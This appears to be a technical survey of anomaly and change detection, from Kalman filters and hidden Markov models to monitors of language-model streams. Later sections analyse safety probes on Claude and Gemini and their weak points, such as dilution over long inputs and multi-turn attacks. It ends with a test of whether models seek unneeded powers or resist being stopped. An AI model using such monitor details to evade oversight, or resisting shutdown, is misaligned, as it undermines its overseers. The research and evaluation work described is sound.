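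1. Before deployment, they train KalmanNet on stable data and then run it on data whose noise or rules change partway through.
2. The true states are known for these data, so CPDNet can learn which patterns of innovations go with large errors.
3. In use, CPDNet needs no true states. When its score exceeds a threshold, KalmanNet takes a small training step that reduces its innovations, and a higher score leads to a larger step.

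CPDNet is meant to ignore changes in the data that the filter can handle, unlike a test for any change. In simulations of a moving object, its score typically differed from the filter's rescaled true error by 0.05 to 0.13.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the complete method, CASA-KalmanNet, on the Lorenz system. The table shows mean squared error in decibels when measurement noise is low. Lower is better, and a difference of 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in squared error.

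| Filter | Correct model | State noise changes without the filter's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | −23.2 | −5.9 |
| CASA-KalmanNet | −13.9 | −14.2 |
| KalmanNet that adapts at every step | −10.7 | −11.1 |
| KalmanNet without adaptation | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| UKF | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Particle filter | 25.6 | 25.6 |

The EKF's squared error was more than eight times smaller than CASA-KalmanNet's with the correct model, but almost seven times larger after the unannounced change. When the filters also started with the wrong parameters, CASA-KalmanNet kept a smaller lead, at −7.3 compared with −5.2, and the UKF often diverged. Poor tuning may explain part of the gap for the UKF and the particle filter, since both did very badly even with the correct model and the particle filter barely improved as the measurements became more precise.

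For anomaly detection, CPDNet's score is more useful than the adaptation that follows it. A filter that trains itself to reduce its innovations will learn to predict a fault, just as an ordinary filter absorbs a drift, so the site should raise an alarm before it allows any adaptation. CPDNet could also miss problems. Zhang and colleagues trained it separately for each type of change and tested it on the same type, and they warn that it may react late, or not at all, to drift much slower than its window.

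### Neural detectors built around a filter

*A Neural Network-Enhanced Kalman Filter for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter to detect anomalies. One set of networks learns how the hidden state changes and how it produces measurements. Those networks are then frozen while another learns the gain by reproducing the measurements, so it doesn't need true states. The anomaly score is either the plain distance or the Mahalanobis distance between the actual and estimated measurements.

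The tests used two sets of server measurements, data from a water pump, and NASA telemetry. The results are average F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| KAN-AD, a neural detector without a filter | 0.938 |
| Neural-enhanced filter, Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 |
| Neural-enhanced filter, plain distance | 0.933 |
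| NSIBF, an earlier neural detector with an unscented filter | 0.918 |

The abstract says the method surpassed all competitive baselines, but the method came second to KAN-AD. Its practical advantages are speed and good results on the smaller server dataset, where KAN-AD did much worse. Much of the speed comes from cutting the stream into 32 pieces and processing them in parallel, which helps more with stored data than with one live stream.

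The learned gain helped, since replacing it with the EKF's gain lowered the F1 score on every dataset. But the Mahalanobis version depends on a single covariance matrix R, which Ma and colleagues estimate from training errors. When they deliberately trained the state model badly, that version deteriorated more than the plain one, with both missed anomalies and false flags. The F1 score stayed above 0.7 even after they added noise with a standard deviation of half the data's range. This surprisingly high score may mean that many anomalies were easy to detect or that the scoring was lenient.

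Baumgartner, de Souza da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, change the data to fit the linear model. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible network, to turn each observation into a hidden vector z_t that follows a bell curve around a mean with a linear rule:

μ_t = A μ_(t−1) + b

If training succeeds, the differences z_t − μ_t on normal data are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A multivariate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether a window of new differences still fits that distribution. The test supplies its own threshold, so the operator doesn't need labelled anomalies to set one. Running it on the training data also shows whether the flow has learned the linear rule.

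On a synthetic signal, the test detected changes in amplitude that the model's likelihood missed because the altered values fell in regions of high density. On TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,080 real series, the likelihood score did better than the test. For series with one variable, the likelihood score ranked seventh with 0.41 on a measure that combines precision and recall, and the test ranked 17th with 0.34. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older linear method, scored 0.42. For series with several variables, the likelihood score achieved 0.35 and PCA 0.31.

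Many real series failed the training check, including all the single-variable series in one collection of heart recordings. Passing did not guarantee good detection. Every series in the stock data passed, but the test scored 0.82 on that data, while an isolation forest scored 0.99. Baumgartner and colleagues recommend a window of at least about D³ observations for *D* dimensions. That is 64 observations for four dimensions but a million for 100, so the test is impractical for whole embeddings unless one first reduces them to a few numbers.

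Neither detector clearly outperforms simpler methods. Both papers used mostly physical or server data, which have regular dynamics that a network can learn. The site's processor load and latency resemble this kind of data more than its photographs do.

### Filters that train a network

Other papers instead combine Kalman filters with neural networks to keep a model up to date. *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) treats the network's weights as the hidden state and the correct label for an input as the measurement. When the label arrives, the innovation is the network's error, and the EKF uses it to correct the weights. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (2023) also uses a Kalman filter to update a classifier.

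The full EKF is impractical for large networks. A million weights require a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, or four terabytes in single precision, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of weights. Chang and colleagues use an approximation whose memory and computing time grow only in proportion to the number of weights, and they report that it learns faster than several alternatives.

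This method learns from a changing stream, but it produces new weights instead of an alarm. It also needs labels, and a site that has labels can test the error rate directly. Retraining the classifier continuously may make monitoring harder, because its scores then change when the inputs do not.

### Which method suits which stream

The table gives a reasonable starting point for the streams the adoption site might record. In every row, the operator should set the final alarm limits from clean data.

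| Stream | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Minute averages of energies or logits, with a slowly changing level | Ordinary Kalman filter, with the estimate compared to a fixed baseline |
| Averages around a constant normal level, with small lasting shifts | CUSUM, or a moving average with a fixed limit |
| Probabilities near 0 or 1 | Log the logits and filter energies or the gap between the top two |
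| Averages with occasional extreme values | Robust Kalman filter, with a separate count of the extreme values |
| Averages whose noise depends on the hour or the traffic | Kalman filter with R measured every minute |
| Scores with correlated errors | One input per user, or a filter that includes the persistent error in its state |
| A few hidden variables with a known nonlinear rule | EKF if the curve is nearly straight over the likely range, otherwise a UKF or particle filter |
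| Server or sensor data with regular but unknown dynamics | Neural-enhanced filter or prediction model, if it beats PCA on the site's own data |
| Abrupt switches between a few conditions | Hidden Markov model |
| Unrelated single requests | Single-input anomaly score, without a filter |
| Strange inputs that receive confident answers | Feature distance or range check, plus some random labels |

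## Hidden states that switch between a few conditions

The Kalman filter's hidden level moves in small random steps. That suits slow changes, but the adoption site also has faults that start and end abruptly, such as the app update that garbled ten minutes of uploads. A hidden Markov model (HMM) fits these faults better. Its hidden state switches at random between a few conditions, such as normal and abnormal. "Markov" means the chance of a switch depends only on the current condition.

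*From Hidden Markov Models to Linear Dynamical Systems* (Minka, 1998) shows that the HMM's equations become those of the Kalman filter when the state is continuous, the rules are linear and the noise follows a bell curve.

### The forward update

Let A_ij be the probability that condition *i* is followed by condition *j*, and b_j(y) the probability of measurement *y* in condition *j*. The forward update stores a probability p(j) for every condition and revises it at each step:

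1. Predict the condition from the last probabilities: q_t(j) = Σ_i p_(t−1)(i) A_ij
2. Weight each prediction by how well it explains the measurement: p_t(j) = q_t(j) b_j(y_t) / Σ_k q_t(k) b_k(y_t)

Suppose the site flags a minute when its average anomaly score exceeds a limit. It flags 5% of normal minutes and 50% of abnormal ones. Each minute, the chance of entering the abnormal condition is 1% and the chance of leaving it is 10%. The average stay in a condition is one divided by the chance of leaving it, so abnormal periods last ten minutes on average.

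If the site is certain that traffic is normal, the predicted probability of the abnormal condition one minute later is 0.01. A flag then raises it to

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.09

The table continues the calculation through three flags and three quiet minutes.

| Minute | Flag | Predicted probability of abnormal | Probability after the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
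| 2 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 4 | No | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 5 | No | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 6 | No | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Each flag multiplies the odds of the abnormal condition by ten, because flags are ten times as common in that condition. A minute without a flag roughly halves the odds, because half of all abnormal minutes also have no flag. If the alarm is set to go off at a probability of 0.9, normal traffic would cause roughly one false alarm every three days, compared with 72 flags a day. The probability also falls by itself when the fault ends, so the method suits bursts.

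### Antenna faults and the unknown condition

An early monitor of this kind applied an HMM to the output of a neural network. Smyth and Mellstrom, in *Fault Diagnosis of Antenna Pointing Systems*, had applied neural networks to the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, a conference paper by Smyth from the early 1990s, describes how an HMM improved the monitor. Every four seconds, the network received 12 features of the sensor data and computed probabilities for the normal condition and three common faults. The HMM then combined these probabilities over time. Smyth chose the transition probabilities from engineering knowledge because faults were too rare to estimate them from data. For example, he assumed a known fault lasts an hour on average, or 900 readings, so the chance of leaving it is 1 in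 900 per reading.

The network had to divide all the probability among the four known conditions, even when the antenna had some other fault. Smyth therefore added an "unknown" condition. A separate density model estimated how probable the features were under the known conditions, and a flat density over a limited range represented the unknown one.

Smyth tested the monitor on a 34-metre antenna in California by introducing two hardware faults for 15 minutes each. The network alone gave noisy results with many potential false alarms, while the version with the HMM was much steadier. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the first fault, the version with the HMM assigned some readings to the unknown condition. Smyth found large disturbances in the raw sensor data behind these readings, which had at first looked like false alarms. Without the unknown condition, the monitor had labelled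 the same readings as one of the known faults. This was a single run of about an hour, but in further tests Smyth left known faults out of the network's training, and the monitor classified them as unknown every time.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose the flat density for data that nobody has seen. Smyth's density model used two features, so doubling the assumed range of each would cut the flat density to a quarter. The monitor would then need stronger evidence to classify a reading as unknown.

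### The time since the last change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use a different hidden state, the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability of a drop is called the hazard, and if it is always 1/λ, changes come every λ observations on average. Fearnhead and Liu independently developed a similar method, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

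The software stores a probability P(r) for every possible run length *r*. When a new score arrives, it takes four steps:

1. For each *r*, compute the probability π_r of the new score, given the scores in that run.
2. Let the run continue: P(r + 1) = P(r) π_r (1 − 1/λ), using the old value of P(r) on the right.
3. Let it end: P(0) = Σ_r P(r) π_r / λ, again using the old values.
4. Divide all the results by their total.

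This is the forward update with run lengths as the conditions. The designer has to specify only the range of levels a new run might have, and doesn't need to describe the abnormal condition in advance.

Suppose the site's minute averages have been around 0 for hours, with a standard deviation of 1, and then jump to exactly 2. Before any scores arrive from a new run, the model's distribution for the run's level is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The table shows the probability that a change has occurred since the jump.

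| Minutes after the jump | λ = 1,000 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

A smaller λ makes the detector more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes, but chance variation also triggers it more often.

The alarm should depend on the total probability of short runs, such as those under 20 minutes. With a constant hazard, P(0) can't be used for this. Steps 2 and 3 split each run's probability in the same proportions whatever the score is, so P(0) is always exactly 1/λ.

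The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so Adams and MacKay discard the least likely ones once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. They demonstrated the method on well-drilling measurements, share prices and the dates of coal-mine disasters, but did not measure detection delay or false alarms. The method has no guaranteed average run length. It also treats scores within a run as independent, so a daily cycle can look like a series of changes. Because each run gets a new level, a return to normal counts as another change, whereas an HMM would assign it to a condition seen before.

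### Switching Kalman filters

A switching Kalman filter combines an HMM's conditions with a continuous hidden level. Murphy (1998), in *Switching Kalman Filters*, describes many variants within one framework. *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (2025) gives the general form, in which each condition *j* has its own linear rules F_j and H_j and noise variances Q_j and R_j.

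Suppose the site's measurement noise has a variance of 1 in the normal condition and 9 in an "erratic" one, which has a predicted probability of 1%. If the next score is 4 above the prediction, it is about 200 times as probable in the erratic condition as in the normal one, and the probability of the erratic condition rises to 67%. The ordinary filter would raise its estimate of the level by 0.38. The switching filter averages the updates for the two conditions, weighted by their probabilities, and raises its estimate by 0.16. It therefore identifies the probable cause of the high score and reduces the score's effect on the estimate.

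An exact calculation needs a separate Kalman filter for every possible history of conditions. With two conditions, an hour of minute averages has 2⁶⁰ histories, or about a billion billion. *Expectation Propogation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (2013) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general solution probably doesn't exist.

Practical methods merge the histories. The interacting multiple model (IMM) filter runs one Kalman filter per condition and repeats these steps:

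1. Blend the previous estimates to give each filter a starting point, weighted by how likely each earlier condition is to have led to that filter's condition.
2. Update every filter with the new measurement.
3. Revise the probability of each condition according to the size of its innovation, as in the forward update.
4. Average the estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

*A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (2015) describes an alternative that needs more computation because it keeps a filter for every pair of successive conditions. Merging loses information, so the IMM filter is not optimal even when every rule is linear. In Willsky's bank of filters, a condition's probability could round to zero and never recover. The IMM filter avoids this problem because the chance of switching keeps every reachable condition possible.

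Switching filters can also include a condition like Smyth's for the unexpected. Quinn and Williams, in *Known Unknowns*, argue that when designers cannot model every condition, they should explicitly include a "novel" one. Quinn, Williams and McIntosh, in *Factorial Switching Linear Dynamical Systems applied to Physiological Condition Monitoring*, call this condition the "X-factor" and use it for variation in patients' measurements that the other conditions do not explain.

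### Two modes of error in self-driving cars

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the neural networks that self-driving cars use to forecast the paths of nearby vehicles. They track the forecast error, such as the average distance between predicted and actual positions. This error varies in ordinary traffic, because steady driving is easier to predict than a sudden cut-in. A detector that assumes one normal level of error may mistake the harder moments for a distribution shift.

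Guo and Su fitted HMMs to errors from three datasets: NGSIM (highways), nuScenes (mixed city traffic) and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). A model with two states, low error and high error, fitted best on all three and with both of the forecasting networks they tested. Their detector, DC-MMD, works as follows:

1. Pair each error with the one before it.
2. Collect the errors in blocks of 50 and use MMD to measure how far each block's pairs are from those in normal data.
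3. Subtract a fixed offset from the result and add it to a CUSUM total.

The use of pairs of neighbouring values comes from *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Suppose errors are high half the time in two streams, but each mode lasts ten steps on average in the first stream, while the modes alternate at almost every step in the second. Single errors have the same distribution in both streams, but neighbouring errors usually match in the first and differ in the second. Some changes affect only longer patterns, so detecting them would require groups of three or more errors and more computation.

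Zhang and colleagues prove that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. They also simulated a solar power system and compared their detector with CUSUM applied to the innovations of a Kalman filter. The filter had one wrong circuit value, and they did not test a correct one. At a delay of about 20 samples, their detector had an average run length of about 4,500, compared with 225 or less for CUSUM.

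The table compares DC-MMD with Mode-CUSUM, an earlier detector by Guo and Su and the best of the alternatives they tested.

| Measure | Detector | Highway | Mixed city | Dense city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | DC-MMD | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | Mode-CUSUM | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| FPR95 | DC-MMD | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| FPR95 | Mode-CUSUM | 36% | 43% | 51% |

DC-MMD was also 15% to 35% faster at similar false alarm rates. When the type of shift was unknown, a version of CUSUM designed for that case was just as fast, with a delay of 16.4 steps compared with DC-MMD's 16.7. But all the OOD scenes were artificial. Guo and Su moved the recorded positions of vehicles by half a metre on average, which raised the average forecast error from 1.17 to 2.89. Real snow or a failing sensor may change the errors in other ways. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from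 the pairs and how much from MMD.

DC-MMD needs the true trajectory to calculate the error. A three-second forecast can be fully scored only after the three seconds have passed, and only if the car can still see the other vehicle. The detector therefore cannot warn that a forecast is bad before the car acts on it. It suits lasting shifts in settings where correct answers arrive automatically and soon.

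The fitted models also poorly match Guo and Su's claim that the high-error mode persists over several steps. Below are their estimated switching probabilities and the average stay each implies, assuming each is the chance of leaving a mode at each step.

| Scene | Switching probability | Average stay in a mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cars following one another on a highway | 0.15 | 6.7 steps |
| Stop-and-go highway traffic | 0.32 | 3.1 steps |
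| Intersection with traffic lights | 0.50 | 2.0 steps |
| Roundabout | 0.87 | 1.1 steps |
| Area with many pedestrians | 0.91 | 1.1 steps |

The claim holds for highways. At a switching probability of 0.50, the current mode gives no information about the next one. At 0.91, the errors alternate between low and high at almost every step instead of persisting. This would be strange, because successive forecasts cover mostly the same future seconds and should have similar errors. Perhaps the switching probability refers to an interval longer than one step, or the two-state model does not describe dense traffic well. The detector may still work in dense traffic, because it only compares pairs of errors with normal pairs and doesn't use the switching probability.

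The false-alarm guarantee is also in doubt. The proof requires the CUSUM total to fall on average when nothing has changed, so the offset must exceed the average MMD of normal blocks. Guo and Su set it to that average, 0.05, so the total has no tendency to fall, and the average run length grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires an offset above 0.40 for blocks of this length. A larger offset would restore the guarantee but make small shifts undetectable.

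The delays are hard to interpret too. Guo and Su report a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps in one test. With separate blocks of 50 steps, if a change came just after the start of a block, the next possible alarm would be almost 50 steps later. Sliding windows, which they mention when discussing computing time, might explain the shorter delay, but their algorithm and proof use separate blocks.

### Does a language model's reliability come in phases?

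In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) apply an HMM to the right and wrong answers of language models. The hidden state represents the condition of the conversation and affects the chance of a correct answer. A mistake early in a long conversation may make later ones more likely, so the answers may not be independent. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, with all the reasoning questions in one continuous conversation and all the coding questions in another.

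For Claude's reasoning, they chose a model with three states:

| State | Correct answers | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 45 questions |
| 2 | 16% | 16 questions |
| 3 | 66% | 21 questions |

The evidence for these apparently distinct phases of good and bad performance is weak. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose the number of states by fitting each model to the first 70% of the answers and testing its predictions on the rest. They found no useful dependence between answers in two of the four conversations, where a single state predicted best. For Claude's reasoning, three states made the whole test sequence only 1.24 times as probable as one state did. For GPT-5.2's coding, the figure was 1.31.

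They also report that the HMM gives a wider range of uncertainty about Claude's reasoning than a model with independent answers, and attribute this to dependence over time. But when they shuffled the answers completely, which destroys any dependence on order, the 95% interval stayed about as wide, at 0.228 compared with 0.218. So the extra states seem to widen the interval whether or not the order matters.

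The evidence for the method is stronger on artificial data. When persistent hidden states generated the data, the HMM's error in estimating reliability was 0.0006, compared with 0.0075 for the independent model. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, because real users don't ask a chatbot a long series of benchmark questions. Live monitoring would also require a way to check each answer.

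### How a wrong model misleads

Too many states can make estimates worse. On artificial data with independent answers, the three-state HMM had an error of 0.0217, compared with 0.0080 for the independent model. The extra states fitted chance variation because the data had no real pattern for them to capture.

A model with too few states can cause false alarms. Suppose dim evening photographs raise the share of flagged minutes at the adoption site from 5% to 20%, although nothing is wrong. Three flags in a row, which normally occur by chance about every six days, would then occur every two and a half hours. The two-state model has no condition for evenings, but the site could add one.

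Unnoticed faults in the clean sample have the opposite effect and make later faults harder to detect. If a tenth of the sample's minutes come from such a fault, the estimated flag rate for normal traffic rises from 5% to 9.5%. Three flags then raise the probability of the abnormal condition to 0.60 rather than 0.89. If the software also learns the states from this sample, it may fit one of them to the fault. An operator who treats every learned state as normal will then get no alarm when the fault returns. Unnoticed faults in DC-MMD's reference data can hide later faults in the same way.

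A clean sample contains no faults, so it can't show how often they start or how long they last. The site has to estimate both from past incidents or engineering knowledge, as Smyth did. The estimate of how often faults start can be rough. In the site's model, lowering the chance of a fault starting from 1% to 0.1% a minute raises the number of consecutive flags needed to reach a probability of 0.89 from three to four.

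## Streams from language models and agents

The adoption site's classifier judges each photograph separately, but the assistant that answers questions about pets works on several timescales. It writes dozens of tokens a second, finishes a turn every minute or so, and may spend ten minutes in one session with a customer. A customer's account accumulates sessions over months, and the provider occasionally replaces the assistant's model. Different anomalies appear on each timescale. A garbled passage lasts a few tokens, a change of subject takes a few turns, and an unannounced model update affects every account at once.

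### Random outputs and dependent observations

A language model's outputs vary even when the model and the prompt stay the same. The software usually draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes, and those probabilities fluctuate too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

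Language models also lack a fixed set of labels. A model may give its top token a low probability only because "puppy", "pup" and "dog" would all fit. A good answer can take many forms, so a person or another model has to check it.

The observations also depend strongly on one another, because the model computes each token from all the earlier ones and each turn becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the correlation between token scores is 0.9 for neighbours and falls by 10% with each further token between them. The variance of a long average is then 19 times as large as for independent scores, so 1,900 tokens provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. A CUSUM with a threshold meant for independent scores would raise far too many false alarms. Conformal test martingales need exchangeable observations, and a conversation isn't exchangeable because some content, such as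 greetings and thanks, tends to appear at particular points.

One remedy is to model the dependence, as the hidden Markov model of chatbot reliability is meant to do. Another is to treat each conversation as one observation, since conversations with different customers are much closer to independent, but a monitor that runs only after a conversation ends cannot interrupt a bad reply.

### Tokens

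*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A linear probe uses the model's activations to score each token. The probe targets only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it is not a general anomaly detector. However, its method of combining token scores would also suit an anomaly score, such as how improbable each token is.

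The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score tokens as they appear. A harmful exchange may open with a page of harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe toward rating that page as possibly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores highest. This weighting barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily penalizes it for confidently rating part of a harmless exchange as harmful.

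They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, and use an exponential moving average after deployment because it requires storing only one number. Suppose ordinary tokens score −4 and the monitor flags an average above 0. A single token at +10 raises a 16-token average only to −3.1. If the text changes and every token scores +2, the average passes 0 after 11 tokens. An exponential moving average that gives the newest token a weight of 0.1 also passes 0 after 11 tokens.

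When the probe's smoothed score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. That figure counts all flags, and the false alarm rate is unknown because nobody knows the correct label for every exchange. They estimate that, for an open model, a probe on every layer needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

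Smoothing removes isolated spikes but not high scores caused by a run of misleading words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of moving average and still finds false positives in harmless text full of specialist terms. In one example, most probes flagged a discussion of game strategy.

Long inputs cause a different problem, because the monitor has to reduce a huge number of token scores to one decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They surrounded requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

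| How the monitor combines token scores | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmful long inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the input | 0.7% | 6.1% |

An average dilutes the evidence, since a 200-token request makes up only 0.02% of a 900,000-token input. Taking the highest value avoids dilution, but it repeats the test at every position, so the highest value tends to rise with input length. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 900,000 is about 4.8. A threshold set on short inputs, as here, is therefore too low for long ones. The ten-token windows are a good compromise,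 and Kramár and colleagues chose the probe that uses them for their further tests.

The chosen probe was trained only on short inputs. Training a probe on long ones gave slightly better results on these two measures (1.2% and 1.3%) but cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe did much worse on conversations whose harmful purpose emerged over several turns, missing 26% of them. It also flagged 11% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

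### Turns

A monitor can detect a change of subject by comparing a fast and a slow average of the messages' embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, scale both averages to length 1 after each turn and compute

D_t = 1 − s_fast · s_slow

The dot product is 1 when the averages point in the same direction, so D starts near 0. The monitor raises an alert when D exceeds a threshold.

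Suppose a customer has asked about kittens for a long time, then switches to a subject whose embedding is at a right angle to the old one. If the fast average gives each new message a weight of 0.5 and the slow one a weight of 0.1, D rises to 0.22 after the first message on the new subject and 0.50 after the third. By the tenth, it has fallen to 0.20 because the slow average has also moved toward the new subject. The Kalman filter adjusts to a jump in the same way.

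Gradual changes are harder to detect here too. If the subject turns by only two degrees per message, D settles near 0.04, even though the conversation has turned by 90 degrees after 45 messages. Comparing each message with the first few would reveal the change, but many ordinary conversations also end far from where they began.

Most of the evidence for HoloAegis concerns a separate score for single messages. This score measures whether a message's embedding is closer to examples of safe text or unsafe text.

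| Benchmark | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ToxicChat, attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.987 |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.987 |
| ToxicChat, toxic messages | 0.958 |
| HaluBench, false statements by models | 0.828 |
| BeaverTails, several kinds of unsafe content | 0.769 |
| XSTest, safe requests that resemble unsafe ones | 0.625 |

The low score on XSTest reflects the same weakness of embedding distance as the example of the two questions about dogs and chocolate. WildGuard, a language model trained as a safety classifier, scored 0.982 on XSTest but only 0.789 on HarmBench.

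The only test of drift detection used 496 conversations. Features from the two averages had an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.684 for a single moving average and 0.656 for the last message alone. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at 0.647 to 0.810 for the two averages and 0.605 to 0.775 for the single one. Li and colleagues fed the features to a trained logistic classifier, so these results don't show how well the simple alert on D works. They report no detection delay and no false alarm rate per conversation. The second version of their paper replaces figures in the first that they could not trace to experimental records. The method is simple enough to try, but anyone adopting it would have to measure how often ordinary customers trigger it.

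### Accounts

Several odd questions from the same customer can be strong evidence of a problem even when each is weak evidence alone. Suppose a token-level monitor flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and the operator wants to find accounts where the rate has risen to 1%. A CUSUM for each account adds log(0.01/0.0005), or 3.0, for every flag and subtracts about 0.01 for every exchange without one. With 100,000 exchanges a day across all accounts, a threshold of 11.5 limits false alarms to about one a day. An account reaches this threshold with four flags in about 50 exchanges.

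This calculation treats the flags on one account as independent, which they are not. A vet who often asks about lethal doses of medicines might set off a flag in 2% of her exchanges, all of them legitimate. Her total would reach the threshold after about 230 exchanges, and again after each reset. The site could compare her with her own history or with other vets. But a personal baseline adapts to slow changes, and comparing her with other vets requires the site to know who its customers are.

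### Has the model changed?

Companies that use a model through a provider's interface can't see when it changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. The AI scribe in the earlier example was updated openly, but the monitor still had to separate the effects of the update from ordinary variation in the clinical notes. Testing the model directly avoids that difficulty because the operator can send the same prompts repeatedly, so any lasting difference in the answers comes from the model or the machines that run it.

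An early approach compares features of the text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had several OpenAI models write reviews and news stories, measured properties such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, and applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each property. The features distinguished the models, which are now old. To reach one decision from *k* tests, Dima and colleagues consider the Bonferroni correction and Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

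Ψ = −2 (log P_1 + … + log P_k)

If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, Ψ follows a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Three p-values of 0.06 then combine to about 0.01. But if the three features are nearly copies of one another, the combined p-value should still be about 0.06. Two measures of vocabulary, for example, would probably overlap a lot.

Log probabilities contain more information than text. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They average each candidate's log probability and compare the averages with earlier ones in a permutation test. This accounts for random variation between identical requests.

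Tests of the method covered 290 altered versions of five open models, some changed by as little as one step of further training.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on longer responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real services every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers. The providers did not confirm these changes, so the error rate in practice is unknown. Repeated testing is also a problem again, since 8,760 hourly tests a year at the 5% level would give about 440 false alarms per service.

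Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The 2026 paper needs only the output tokens. It relies on the temperature T, a setting that divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. If two tokens lead with a difference of δ between their logits, the first appears with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

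When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time. If a tiny change in the model moves δ, the difference between their logits, to 0.01, the first token's share rises to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, which is almost impossible to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt with a clear favourite is useless at that temperature, because the same token appears before and after the change.

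The method finds near-ties by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most production services. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints and report accuracy close to that of methods using log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. They analyse only the first token of each answer because dependence between later tokens complicates the mathematics, and they assume that separate answers are independent. That assumption could fail if requests sent together share a batch or a processor, so spreading them over time is safer.

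### Has its behaviour changed?

All these tests react to any change, including a harmless software update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether a model's behaviour has become worse. Thirty questions test whether a model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases. A further 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second model classifies the answers.

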